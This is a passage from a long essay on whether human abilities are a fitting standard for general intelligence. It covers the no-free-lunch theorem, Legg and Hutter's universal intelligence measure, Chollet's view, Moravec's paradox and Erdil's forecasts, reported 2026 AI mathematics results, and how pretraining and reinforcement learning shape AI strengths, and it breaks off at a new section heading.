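The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hassabis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", who can understand anything that has an explanation. He reasons that since a brain can follow any program, another mind could surpass it only in speed and memory, and people can get more of both from computers. He thinks that believing a superior mind could grasp truths that people with computers never could is like believing in the supernatural.

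The weak step in this argument is the move from following a program to understanding something. Someone who worked through a program by hand for 317 years might get the right answer without knowing why it was right. To understand it, they would need to see how the parts fit together, and people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Notation helps because it packs many things into one. A mathematician can use a theorem as a single step without rechecking its proof.

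Deutsch would be right if every explanation could be broken into pieces small enough for a human mind. The history of science gives some support to this idea, but nobody has shown that it is always possible. Even if it is, some explanations might take longer than a lifetime to work through. His view also doesn't support the human template, because whether a mind is a universal explainer doesn't determine how good it should be at arithmetic compared with recognising faces.

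### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite a mathematical result against the idea of a fully general intelligence. The result is the no-free-lunch theorem for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all search methods that never check the same place twice perform equally well on average across every possible function on a given set of inputs.

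An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens the boxes in the order A, B, C and another in the order C, B, A. The table gives how many boxes each searcher opens to find a prize.

| Boxes with prizes | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| None | no prize to find | no prize to find |
| C | 3 | 1 |
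| B | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 3 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Every other order also gives a total of 11. A searcher who gains on some arrangements loses exactly as much on others.

Related theorems apply to learning. Suppose someone has opened A and B and has to guess what is in C. Guessing that C matches B is right in four of the eight arrangements, and guessing the opposite is right in the other four. If the two alternating arrangements (a prize only in B, or prizes in A and C but not B) never occur, the first guess is right in four of the remaining six cases and the second in only two.

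Averaging over all eight arrangements amounts to deciding the contents of each box by a separate coin toss, so the contents of A and B give no information about C. If the world were like this, nobody could learn anything from experience. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that humans are more specialised than any other learner, and it doesn't show how well any mind does in a world with regular patterns.

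Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls the average over all possible functions a tool for proving other results. It was never meant to describe the world. A method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is applied to. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) notes that the set of all possible functions includes many "unnatural" ones that would never arise in real problems.

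Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that the result holds for a set of equally likely functions exactly when shuffling the inputs of any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set. If a single prize is equally likely to be in any of the three boxes, the set meets this condition and no search order is better than another. If the prize is never in C, the set doesn't meet it, and a sensible searcher leaves C until last. Few sets meet the condition. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 possible sets of arrangements do, and with four boxes, only 31 of 65,535 do.

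But Wolpert warns against dismissing the theorem too quickly. Knowing that some problems are more common than others doesn't justify any particular method, because the method might suit the rare ones. His example is cross-validation, in which a researcher picks whichever prediction method did best on data held back for testing. Averaged over all problems, picking the method that did worst works just as well. No scientist would do that, so they must be assuming something about the world that makes past success a good guide. Wolpert says nobody has stated this assumption precisely.

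The theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every possible problem, but it allows for a mind that does well across all the problems our world is likely to present. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue against such breadth on the grounds that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would follow if the system had to learn every task from scratch, but someone who learns arithmetic once can use it for cooking, carpentry and accounts. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, and can hurt when they compete for capacity. Only experiments can show which effect is larger in a given system.

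### A measure that leaves people out

If human abilities are a poor standard, an obvious alternative is to define intelligence without mentioning humans. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
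- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Total reward can never exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
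- Σ means adding up the results for all computable environments of this kind.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their environments is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. A more intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

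The weights favour agents that do well in many environments. If there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, a specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex one and nothing elsewhere would score 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A generalist that earned 0.6 in all three would score about 0.094, nearly a hundred times as much. Legg and Hutter expect the chess computer Deep Blue to score very low for the same reason. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to the measure because the environments don't have equal weights.

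Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence contains no list of human abilities and no human scores. Humans are one kind of agent among others, and would not necessarily score well. Legg and Hutter expect humans to do well in extremely simple environments, but they point out that much of the brain is set up to process information from human senses. They leave open whether some learning programs would score higher than humans.

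The measure still depends on the reference machine, however. Switching machines changes each environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. That is often harmless when measuring the complexity of long files, but a change of 50 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about 10^15.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of reference machine matters. They take any fixed policy that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the same button. They then describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to this policy, but never gives another reward once the agent departs from it. A suitable reference machine gives this environment so much weight that an agent that always presses the button scores close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on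 the original machine, can score close to the minimum on the new one. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to propose, is "entirely subjective".

Such machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between *simple* reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. That may be true, but nobody has found a principled way to choose a reference machine. A person could choose one on which the programs for tracking animals and reading faces are very short, which would make human abilities the standard again.

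Another weakness comes from the strong preference for simple environments. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet environments below that level determine nearly the whole score. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. The rules of chess take more than that to describe on any ordinary machine, so chess and most other things people care about hardly affect the score.

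Finally, no program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the original definition is unsuitable for testing real systems directly. Legg and Hutter suggest running an agent on a large sample of randomly generated environments, but the tester has to choose how to generate them.

### Chollet's case for a human range of tasks

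Chollet agrees that human intelligence is specialised but concludes that researchers should still measure machines against it. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure takes into account what the system started with (its *priors*), how much experience it had, and how different the new situations are from those it has seen.

This definition separates intelligence from skill, because developers can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A program could in principle master any video game by storing a good move for a dense sample of situations and looking up the nearest match. It would play well but understand nothing about other games. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions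 found within days how to beat it reliably.

LeCun also thinks that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. But Chollet's definition, unlike a simple measure of learning speed, accounts for head starts. It counts the Spanish speaker's head start in Italian as a prior or as experience, not as intelligence. Such head starts are hard to measure fairly. A person who learns a new card game in ten minutes draws on years of other games and on whatever natural selection built into the brain, while a language model draws on its training text, and there is no agreed way to measure both on the same scale.

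Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness to explain why it should be measured over a human range of tasks. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so a statistician could extract a general fitness factor from their results. Yet even the fittest person can't survive unprotected on Venus. Human bodies can do far more than they evolved to do, but their range is still limited, and he thinks the same is true of minds. Any measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and he considers tasks relevant to humans the only range that researchers can now meaningfully assess. He built his ARC puzzles on this basis.

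Chollet's argument supports choosing tasks that matter to people, but not necessarily tasks that people are good at. Predicting how a protein folds, for example, matters a great deal to medicine, and no unaided person can do it well. The argument also doesn't make human intelligence the upper limit. Chollet sees no reason to assume that humans learn as efficiently as a system could, and he allows that machines might also handle a wider range of tasks.

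### What the word "general" has to do with it

Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Hassabis and LeCun agree that computers play better chess than Carlsen and that finite brains have to specialise. Hassabis calls people general because of how much they can do, and LeCun disagrees because of how much they can't. In ordinary use, something can be general and still have limits. A general hospital, for example, treats most illnesses but sends some patients elsewhere. Hassabis's use is more helpful, because if the word applied only to a mind that could handle every possible problem, it would apply to nothing. But he weakens his case by defending it with Turing machines, since that argument would make an old laptop general too.

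Other disagreements are about facts. Deutsch could be wrong that people can understand every explanation, and Goldfeder and colleagues could be wrong that systems built for one field will keep beating broader ones. Experiments can also test how quickly human performance falls as tasks become less like those our ancestors faced, and the route-finding results are early evidence.

The choice of tasks for a test depends on what the tester wants to know. An employer deciding whether a machine can replace a clerk should use the clerk's tasks. Someone worried that a machine might do things no person can should include tasks that people do very badly.

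Humans are a good example of general intelligence in the ordinary sense, and may be the only good one apart from the machines being tested. But a single example shows that a wide-ranging mind is possible while giving little indication of which abilities another would have, or in what proportions.

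## Whether skills that evolved long ago are harder for machines

The human abilities that have been evolving longest may be the hardest to reproduce in machines. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec proposed this in *Mind Children* (1988) to explain a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. Computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but engineers found it difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around.

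Moravec thought that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain a billion years of experience of surviving. People are so good at seeing and moving that they don't notice how hard both are. Abstract thought, in contrast, is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". He argued that it isn't very difficult in itself, and only seems so because people have not mastered it.

On this explanation, "hard for machines" means hard to do as well as a person does. Matching people at catching a ball is a higher standard than matching them at mental arithmetic. The explanation fits the ceiling claim. People should be furthest below the best possible performance at the skills selection has had the least time to improve, and machines should overtake them at those skills first.

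### Old and strongly selected

A skill's age alone can't explain how hard it is for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet, as Erdil pointed out in December 2024, computers exchange information far faster than people do. He added a second condition, that doing the skill better must also have raised fitness a great deal. Communicating well brings little advantage to an animal whose companions communicate badly, so he thinks selection for it was weak until human culture began to change quickly. Perception and movement meet both conditions, but general reasoning is too recent to meet the first.

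Erdil estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second. A 30-year-old has lived for roughly a billion seconds, so their brain has used between 10^23 and 10^25 operations to learn everything they know. The leading AI systems of 2024 had already used more operations than that, and far more data. He reasoned that if people still did better at some tasks, brains must have better algorithms for those tasks. A genome is far too small to hold an adult's knowledge, so selection must have produced this advantage mainly by improving how brains learn.

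Erdil admits that extra time helps only if evolution had not already found the best design. He takes AI's poor performance at some tasks as a sign that long selection does lead to much better systems. This reasoning is partly circular, because the theory is supposed to explain that poor performance.

### Variation between people as a clue

Nobody can directly measure how strongly selection acted on a skill over millions of years, so Erdil suggests estimating it from how much people differ in that skill. Strong selection tends to remove differences. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but he thinks some mathematicians could easily be ten times as productive as others for genetic reasons. Machines should master a skill early if the best people far outperform typical people after the same amount of training. He ranks chess as easiest for machines, then language,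 then control of the muscles.

In chess, for example, Magnus Carlsen's best rating was about 1,300 points above that of a decent club player. Under the rating formula, the club player's expected score against him is 1/(1 + 10^(1300/400)), or about one point in 1,800 games. Practice doesn't account for all such differences. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found in 2007 that some Argentinian players reached master level after about 3,000 hours of practice, while others needed more than 23,000.

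Language and movement vary much less, but it is hard to tell which varies less. In 2016 Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated that 20-year-old Americans in the bottom 5% for vocabulary know about 27,000 words, and those in the top 5% about 52,000. Typical marathon finishers take a little over twice as long as the fastest runners. Both gaps are roughly twofold, but they compare different groups. Word counts, running times and chess ratings also have no common unit, a problem that Wallace's ratios shared.

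The order in which machines gained these skills does not fit Erdil's ranking neatly either. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. By 2000, Honda's humanoid robots could walk across level floors and climb stairs, about two decades before chatbots wrote fluent English. Walking over rubble or ice as well as a person does is much harder, so whether machines learned to walk before they learned to write depends on the standard set for each skill.

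People can also be similarly skilled for reasons unrelated to selection. Careful adults all play noughts and crosses perfectly, yet it is among the easiest games for a machine. Everyone also spends thousands of hours walking and talking in childhood, while few people spend that long on chess. Erdil advises holding training time fixed and treating variation in ability as one signal among many. Even then, variation is useful only for skills at which people still have room to improve.

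### The mathematical record of 2026

Erdil used the theory to forecast which work machines would take over first. He expected AI to take over software engineering early, along with the abstract parts of mathematics and science, art forms that need no physical skill, and large parts of senior management. He expected it to take longer with work that demands dexterity, such as car repair, plumbing and surgery.

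Recent results in mathematics support his view. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the answers were hard to judge without experts. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. By August the company had new results on ten more problems, which took about $2,000 worth of computation to find, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that in September OpenAI's model settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations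 for the motion of fluids can break down.

Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. The company sorted them into 372 groups, having given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT's Pro mode (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

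*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions in special cases to another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs. Only 78 are counterexamples, which a program might find by searching through many cases. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

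The most famous problem on which AI has made progress is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October AI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

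On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two independent tools established that the final theorem exactly matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

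Alpöge chose the general strategy for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude supplied much of the technical argument. The proof still came far earlier than expected. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that only a week earlier, forecasters had put the proof at 2035.

### Software, writing and management

Machines also made early progress in software engineering. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. Anthropic's best model solved 49% of them in October 2024, two months before Erdil's forecast, and 81% in November 2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also an enormous piece of code, although it has no users whose requirements might change.

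Writing is harder to score because readers disagree about quality. In a 2025 experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers and language models imitated award-winning authors in short passages. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only instructions and examples. They leaned towards the machine versions after the researchers trained a model on the imitated author's complete works. This supports the forecast for short passages, but it doesn't show that a model can keep a novel coherent for hundreds of pages.

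Erdil was more cautious about management, expecting AI to make managers more productive while law and custom kept people in those jobs. There is little evidence so far. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude lost money in the first trial, partly by selling metal cubes below cost, but newer models mostly made a profit in a second trial later that year. Running a small shop is so different from running a large company that Erdil's forecast remains untested.

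### Robots and manual trades

Machines can master driving, a task that relies on perceptual skills that evolved long ago. Arvind Narayanan notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and that such cars are already much safer than human drivers. But a car has only a few controls, mainly the steering, accelerator and brakes, whereas a human hand can move in more than 20 independent ways and people adjust their grip by touch.

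Household robots have been much less reliable. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots with two arms tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to them. Later that year, the BEHAVIOR challenge tested programs on 50 long household tasks in a simulator, and the winner earned 26% of the available credit.

The automation of surgery has advanced further than Erdil's grouping of surgery with plumbing might suggest. In July 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University and their colleagues reported that a robot had clipped and cut the vessels of eight pig gallbladders without human help. It succeeded every time, though more slowly than a surgeon. The test covered one stage of one operation, on organs outside a living body, which don't bleed or move with breathing. Plumbers and mechanics face different complications, since the parts they repair are often corroded,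 hidden or non-standard.

These results fit Erdil's forecast that machines would learn mathematics before manual trades. They date from 2025, and robots have probably improved since. But Erdil predicted an order, and mathematics has already come first, so he would not be refuted even if robots suddenly learned plumbing.

### The tasks that researchers leave out

A few successful forecasts don't establish a general rule. Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A test would need a sample of tasks, with a measure of how hard each one is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and programmers quietly automate them. Others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or deciphering lost scripts, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. Attention goes to tasks that are easy for only one of the two, such as football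 for people and searching the web for machines.

To see how much this could matter, suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and researchers discuss every task in the two mixed groups but only one in twenty of the others.

| Group of tasks | All tasks | Tasks that researchers discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 400 | 20 |
| Hard for both | 400 | 20 |
| Easy for people, hard for machines | 100 | 100 |
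| Hard for people, easy for machines | 100 | 100 |
| Correlation between human and machine difficulty | +0.6 | −0.67 |

In each column, half the tasks are easy for people and half are easy for machines, so the correlation equals the share of tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, minus the share that are easy for one and hard for the other. For all tasks this is 80% minus 20%, or +0.6. For the tasks that researchers discuss, it is about 17% minus 83%, or −0.67. The paradox appears in the second column even though the opposite is true of tasks in general. Ignoring three quarters of the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both would be enough to reduce the correlation to zero.

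The example also casts doubt on the difficulty claim, which requires a near-zero correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for machines. If the correlation were actually +0.6, a task that people find hard would be hard for machines four times out of five, and human difficulty would be a good guide. Erdil also rejects the idea that human and machine difficulty are unrelated. He thinks brains and artificial networks work in basically similar ways, and that natural selection for some abilities over others hides a correlation we would otherwise expect.

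But Narayanan has not measured the correlation either, and it may have no definite value, because it depends on which tasks are counted. Someone who counts noughts and crosses on every size of board as a separate task can add as many easy tasks as they like. The right sample of tasks also depends on its purpose. An employer cares about paid work, which excludes most tasks that nobody can do, so the correlation for paid work could be very different from the one for all tasks.

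OpenAI's October release fills in one part of the table, because the company said how many problems it had tried. All of the roughly 4,000 were open problems, so people had found them hard. The model had results on 372 (about 9%) and fully solved about 234 (6%). More than 90% were therefore still hard for both people and machines, at least for that model with the computation it had. Someone who saw only the successes might have concluded that whatever mathematicians find hard is easy for machines. The release still can't show whether difficulty for people correlates with difficulty for machines, because the sample contained no problems that people find easy.

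Yudkowsky points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody could have selected it afterwards for being easy. After the earlier results, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky's point is a good answer for the Riemann hypothesis, though one problem can't establish a general pattern.

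### Examples that events have overtaken

Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning able to replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". AI has since solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for generations. His distinction between open and closed fields still partly holds, because a conjecture is a precise question and a computer can check the answer. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and those decisions can't be checked with proof software.

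He also listed NP-complete problems among the tasks that will probably always be hard for AI. One of them, 3-SAT, is to decide whether any combination of values for a set of yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

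The refutation removes one reason for thinking that NP-complete problems are as hard as researchers had supposed, but they could still be very hard. No one knows whether some method solves them all in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size, which is the P versus NP question. Even if the time grows more slowly than exponentially, it can still be impractically long. If a problem with n variables took 2^√n steps, one with 10,000 variables would take 2^100, or about 10^30. But these limits concern the worst cases. Programs have long solved 3-SAT problems from chip design with a million variables, because these problems have a structure that the programs can exploit.

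Narayanan, who doubts the evolutionary explanation, suggests that reasoning may build on everything animal brains had already learned to do, in which case there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for machines to acquire. Moravec himself wrote that reasoning works only because much older, unconscious knowledge supports it. But in 2026, models without bodies proved theorems that people could not. These models had learned from a great deal of human writing, though, and may have absorbed from it some of what people learn by seeing and moving.

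### Other explanations for the pattern

Even where older skills are harder for machines, evolution may not be the cause. Mathematics, for example, differs from plumbing in many ways besides the age of the skills involved.

| Task | Old, strongly selected skill? | Plentiful data? | Quick, reliable check? | Needs a body? | Machines near human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | no | yes | yes | no | 1990s |
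| Recognising objects in photographs | yes | yes | yes | no | 2010s |
| Writing fluent English | partly | yes | no | no | early 2020s |
| Proving new theorems | no | partly | yes | no | 2026 |
| Housework | yes | no | partly | yes | not by 2025 |

One explanation for why machines struggle with physical skills is a lack of training data. The internet holds trillions of words, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel as they work. Physical Intelligence found that its robots did better in unfamiliar homes as their training covered more homes. With about 100, they came close to a model that had trained in the test homes. Erdil includes this explanation in his own. He expects machines to master a task early if they can train on far more data for it than a person sees in a lifetime. Object recognition is an ancient skill, but photographs are plentiful, and machines mastered it long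 before housework.

Narayanan suggests that AI has trouble with legal reasoning because nobody can tell it, immediately and accurately, which of a million arguments are good. In mathematics a proof checker can do this, and training can reward the proofs that pass. Human mathematicians have also come to depend on such checks. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, mentions that the mathematician Buckmaster held back a result because the proof checker Lean had not yet verified it. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI itself. Fluent writing is the main exception to the pattern that AI does best where answers can be checked, because models learned it by predicting text, with no reliable measure of good prose.

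Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox reflects what AI researchers consider worth working on. Companies have put great effort into mathematics, and a less prestigious field might look harder only because fewer people have tried it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because robotics has attracted able researchers and a lot of money for decades.

A skill may be hard for machines because of their hardware rather than the skill's age. Researchers had most of the ideas behind modern image recognition in the 1980s, but performance jumped only around 2012, after they began running them on graphics chips. A robot's body could also limit it, but if a person can do the task by steering the robot remotely, the body must be good enough. In the BEHAVIOR challenge, people had completed the tasks by steering the same simulated robot, so the failures came from the programs that controlled it.

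Checkable answers and data explain more of the table than evolution does, but none of these explanations is enough by itself. Predicting share prices is a recent skill that needs no body, and it has plentiful data and answers that are easy to check. Machines should find it easy according to all of these explanations, yet Narayanan rightly lists it as hard for both humans and machines. It is hard because traders quickly remove any exploitable pattern.

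### A study that could separate them

Researchers could begin by drawing a random sample of tasks before looking at how machines do on any of them. The US government's O*NET database, which lists around 19,000 tasks that workers perform, would be a reasonable source. With a sample of 400, they could estimate a correlation of 0.6 to within about 0.06. Since the database covers only work that people already do, they would also need a sample of unsolved problems to represent tasks that are hard for everyone.

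To test whether older skills are harder for machines, researchers would record how well ordinary adults do each task after a fixed amount of practice, and how much their results vary. Biologists who had not seen the machine scores would judge how old the underlying skill is and how strongly selection acted on it. The researchers would also need to know how much training data exists, how long it takes to check an answer, how much companies spend on the problem, and whether a person can do the task by remote control. They would then publish their predictions and see which tasks machines master over the next few years.

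The possible causes of difficulty tend to occur together, since old skills usually need a body and leave no written record. The sample of skills should therefore include many exceptions. For example, recognising voices is an old skill with ample recordings, and arguing in court is a recent one with slow and unreliable feedback.

An experiment could separate the causes more cleanly. People and a model would learn two invented tasks, with the same kind of examples and the same scoring. One task would be telling two imaginary animals apart in pictures, which draws on an old skill, and the other would be learning an arbitrary rule for strings of symbols. Suppose people needed 10 pictures and 200 strings, while the model needed 1,000 of each. People would have a hundredfold advantage on the pictures but only a fivefold advantage on the strings. That difference would support Moravec and Erdil,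 because neither data nor checking could explain it. If people had the same advantage on both tasks, the result would count against the evolutionary explanation.

However, adults would bring a lifetime of looking at real animals to the first task, so some of their advantage could come from experience. Newly hatched chicks have no such experience. The psychologist Justin Wood and his colleagues have raised chicks in chambers where the researchers control everything the birds see, and trained models on simulated views from the same chambers. Any advantage the chicks still have over the models is much more likely to come from evolution.

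## How training shapes what AI systems are good and bad at

If natural selection explains some of the strengths and weaknesses of human minds, training should help explain those of AI systems. In late 2026, models that prove theorems still produce cluttered charts, and OpenAI's research agents succeed three times as often at one kind of task as at another. Training explains some of this unevenness, but it is a poor explanation for other parts.

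### From predicting text to passing checks

AI companies keep the details of their newest models secret, but they have described the main stages of training for earlier ones. A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start as random values. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the network receives a stretch of human text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its penalty, or loss, is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris", a network that gave "Paris" a 50% chance has a loss of one bit, and one that gave it 80% has a loss of about a third of a bit. Backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The training program then adjusts all the weights at once in the direction that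 lowers the loss.

The result is a system that continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further on example dialogues and on people's ratings of its answers.

Developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two attempts out of ten succeed, the average is 0.2, so each success counts for +0.8 and each failure for −0.2. Karpathy, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), called this the major new stage of 2025. He noted that models trained on mathematics and code puzzles began to break problems into intermediate calculations without being told to.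 The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a pretrained model only for correct answers and correct format, and the model's accuracy on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

If all ten attempts fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve occasionally after pretraining. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that models with this training did better on their first attempt, but that the original models solved at least as many problems when given hundreds of attempts. The training had mainly made rare good answers common. That may be less true of current systems, which have solved problems that nobody had solved before.

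### Selection and training compared

Reinforcement learning is the training stage that most resembles natural selection. If a model chooses among a fixed set of answers and training follows the natural gradient, the probability p of an answer changes at the rate p × (r − R), where r is that answer's reward and R is the average reward. This is the replicator equation, with answers in place of gene variants and reward in place of fitness. Real training only approximates it, because every change to the weights also affects the model's answers to other problems.

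| | Natural selection | Predicting text | Reinforcement learning with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | expected offspring | probability given to the actual next token | score from a checker |
| Source of changes | random mutation and recombination | calculated change to every weight | random variation between attempts, then calculated change to every weight |
| Feedback | which individuals reproduced | a score for every token | often one score per attempt |
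| Kept between rounds | genes, and in humans some culture | all the weights | all the weights |
| Length of a round | about 25 years in humans | seconds | seconds to hours |

Calculating the direction of each change makes a large difference. A random change to a billion weights typically has only about one part in 30,000 of its length (1/√1,000,000,000) along the line of steepest improvement, and half the time it points the wrong way. Selection partly makes up for this by testing many variants at once.

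DeepSeek's V3 model, from 2024, went through about 240,000 training steps in under two months. The human line has had about as many generations since it split from the chimpanzee line some six million years ago, assuming 25 years per generation. But most of the model's training steps used scores for its predictions of about 60 million tokens.

Training an AI model takes much more energy than educating a person, but far less computation than evolution did. OpenAI reported that its open model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which is 240 years for one chip or nine days for 10,000. At full power, the chips would have used about 1.5 gigawatt-hours, 280 times what a brain uses in 30 years. They performed around 10^25 operations, while the lowest published estimate for rerunning the evolution of nervous systems is more than 10^38.

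### What dies with each generation

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues against the prediction that AI abilities will make a sudden leap, as human abilities did once culture began to outpace genetic change. He considers the most important difference between evolution and AI training to be what each process keeps. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes them slightly.

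Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Human culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes. The update rate and the surviving fraction are both guesses, but even if the result is a thousand times too high, culture would still be about 100 times faster.

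On this account, the human leap happened because evolution had preserved almost none of what individual animals learned. AI developers avoid this loss by using most of their computation for one large training run rather than for millions of short-lived learners.

Pope concedes that developers train each new model from scratch, but notes that each uses far more computation than the one before. If every model uses four times as much as its predecessor, perfect reuse of all earlier training would add 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or only a third, to the newest model's computation. A new method would therefore gain little by recovering that earlier learning. Developers also keep their code, data and experimental results, and often use older models to write training material for newer ones.

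Pope accepts that progress could speed up in a different way if AI systems contribute to AI research, which they have begun to do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The research organisation METR put Anthropic's rate of improvement on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. So far, as Pope expected, this change is much smaller than the one culture brought about.

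His general principle is that if we know why something happened in evolution, and that cause is missing from AI development, evolution is no guide to AI on that point. So the evolutionary argument can explain why people have poor working memories, but someone who wants to know where a machine will fail has to study how developers trained it.

### Predicting errors from the training task

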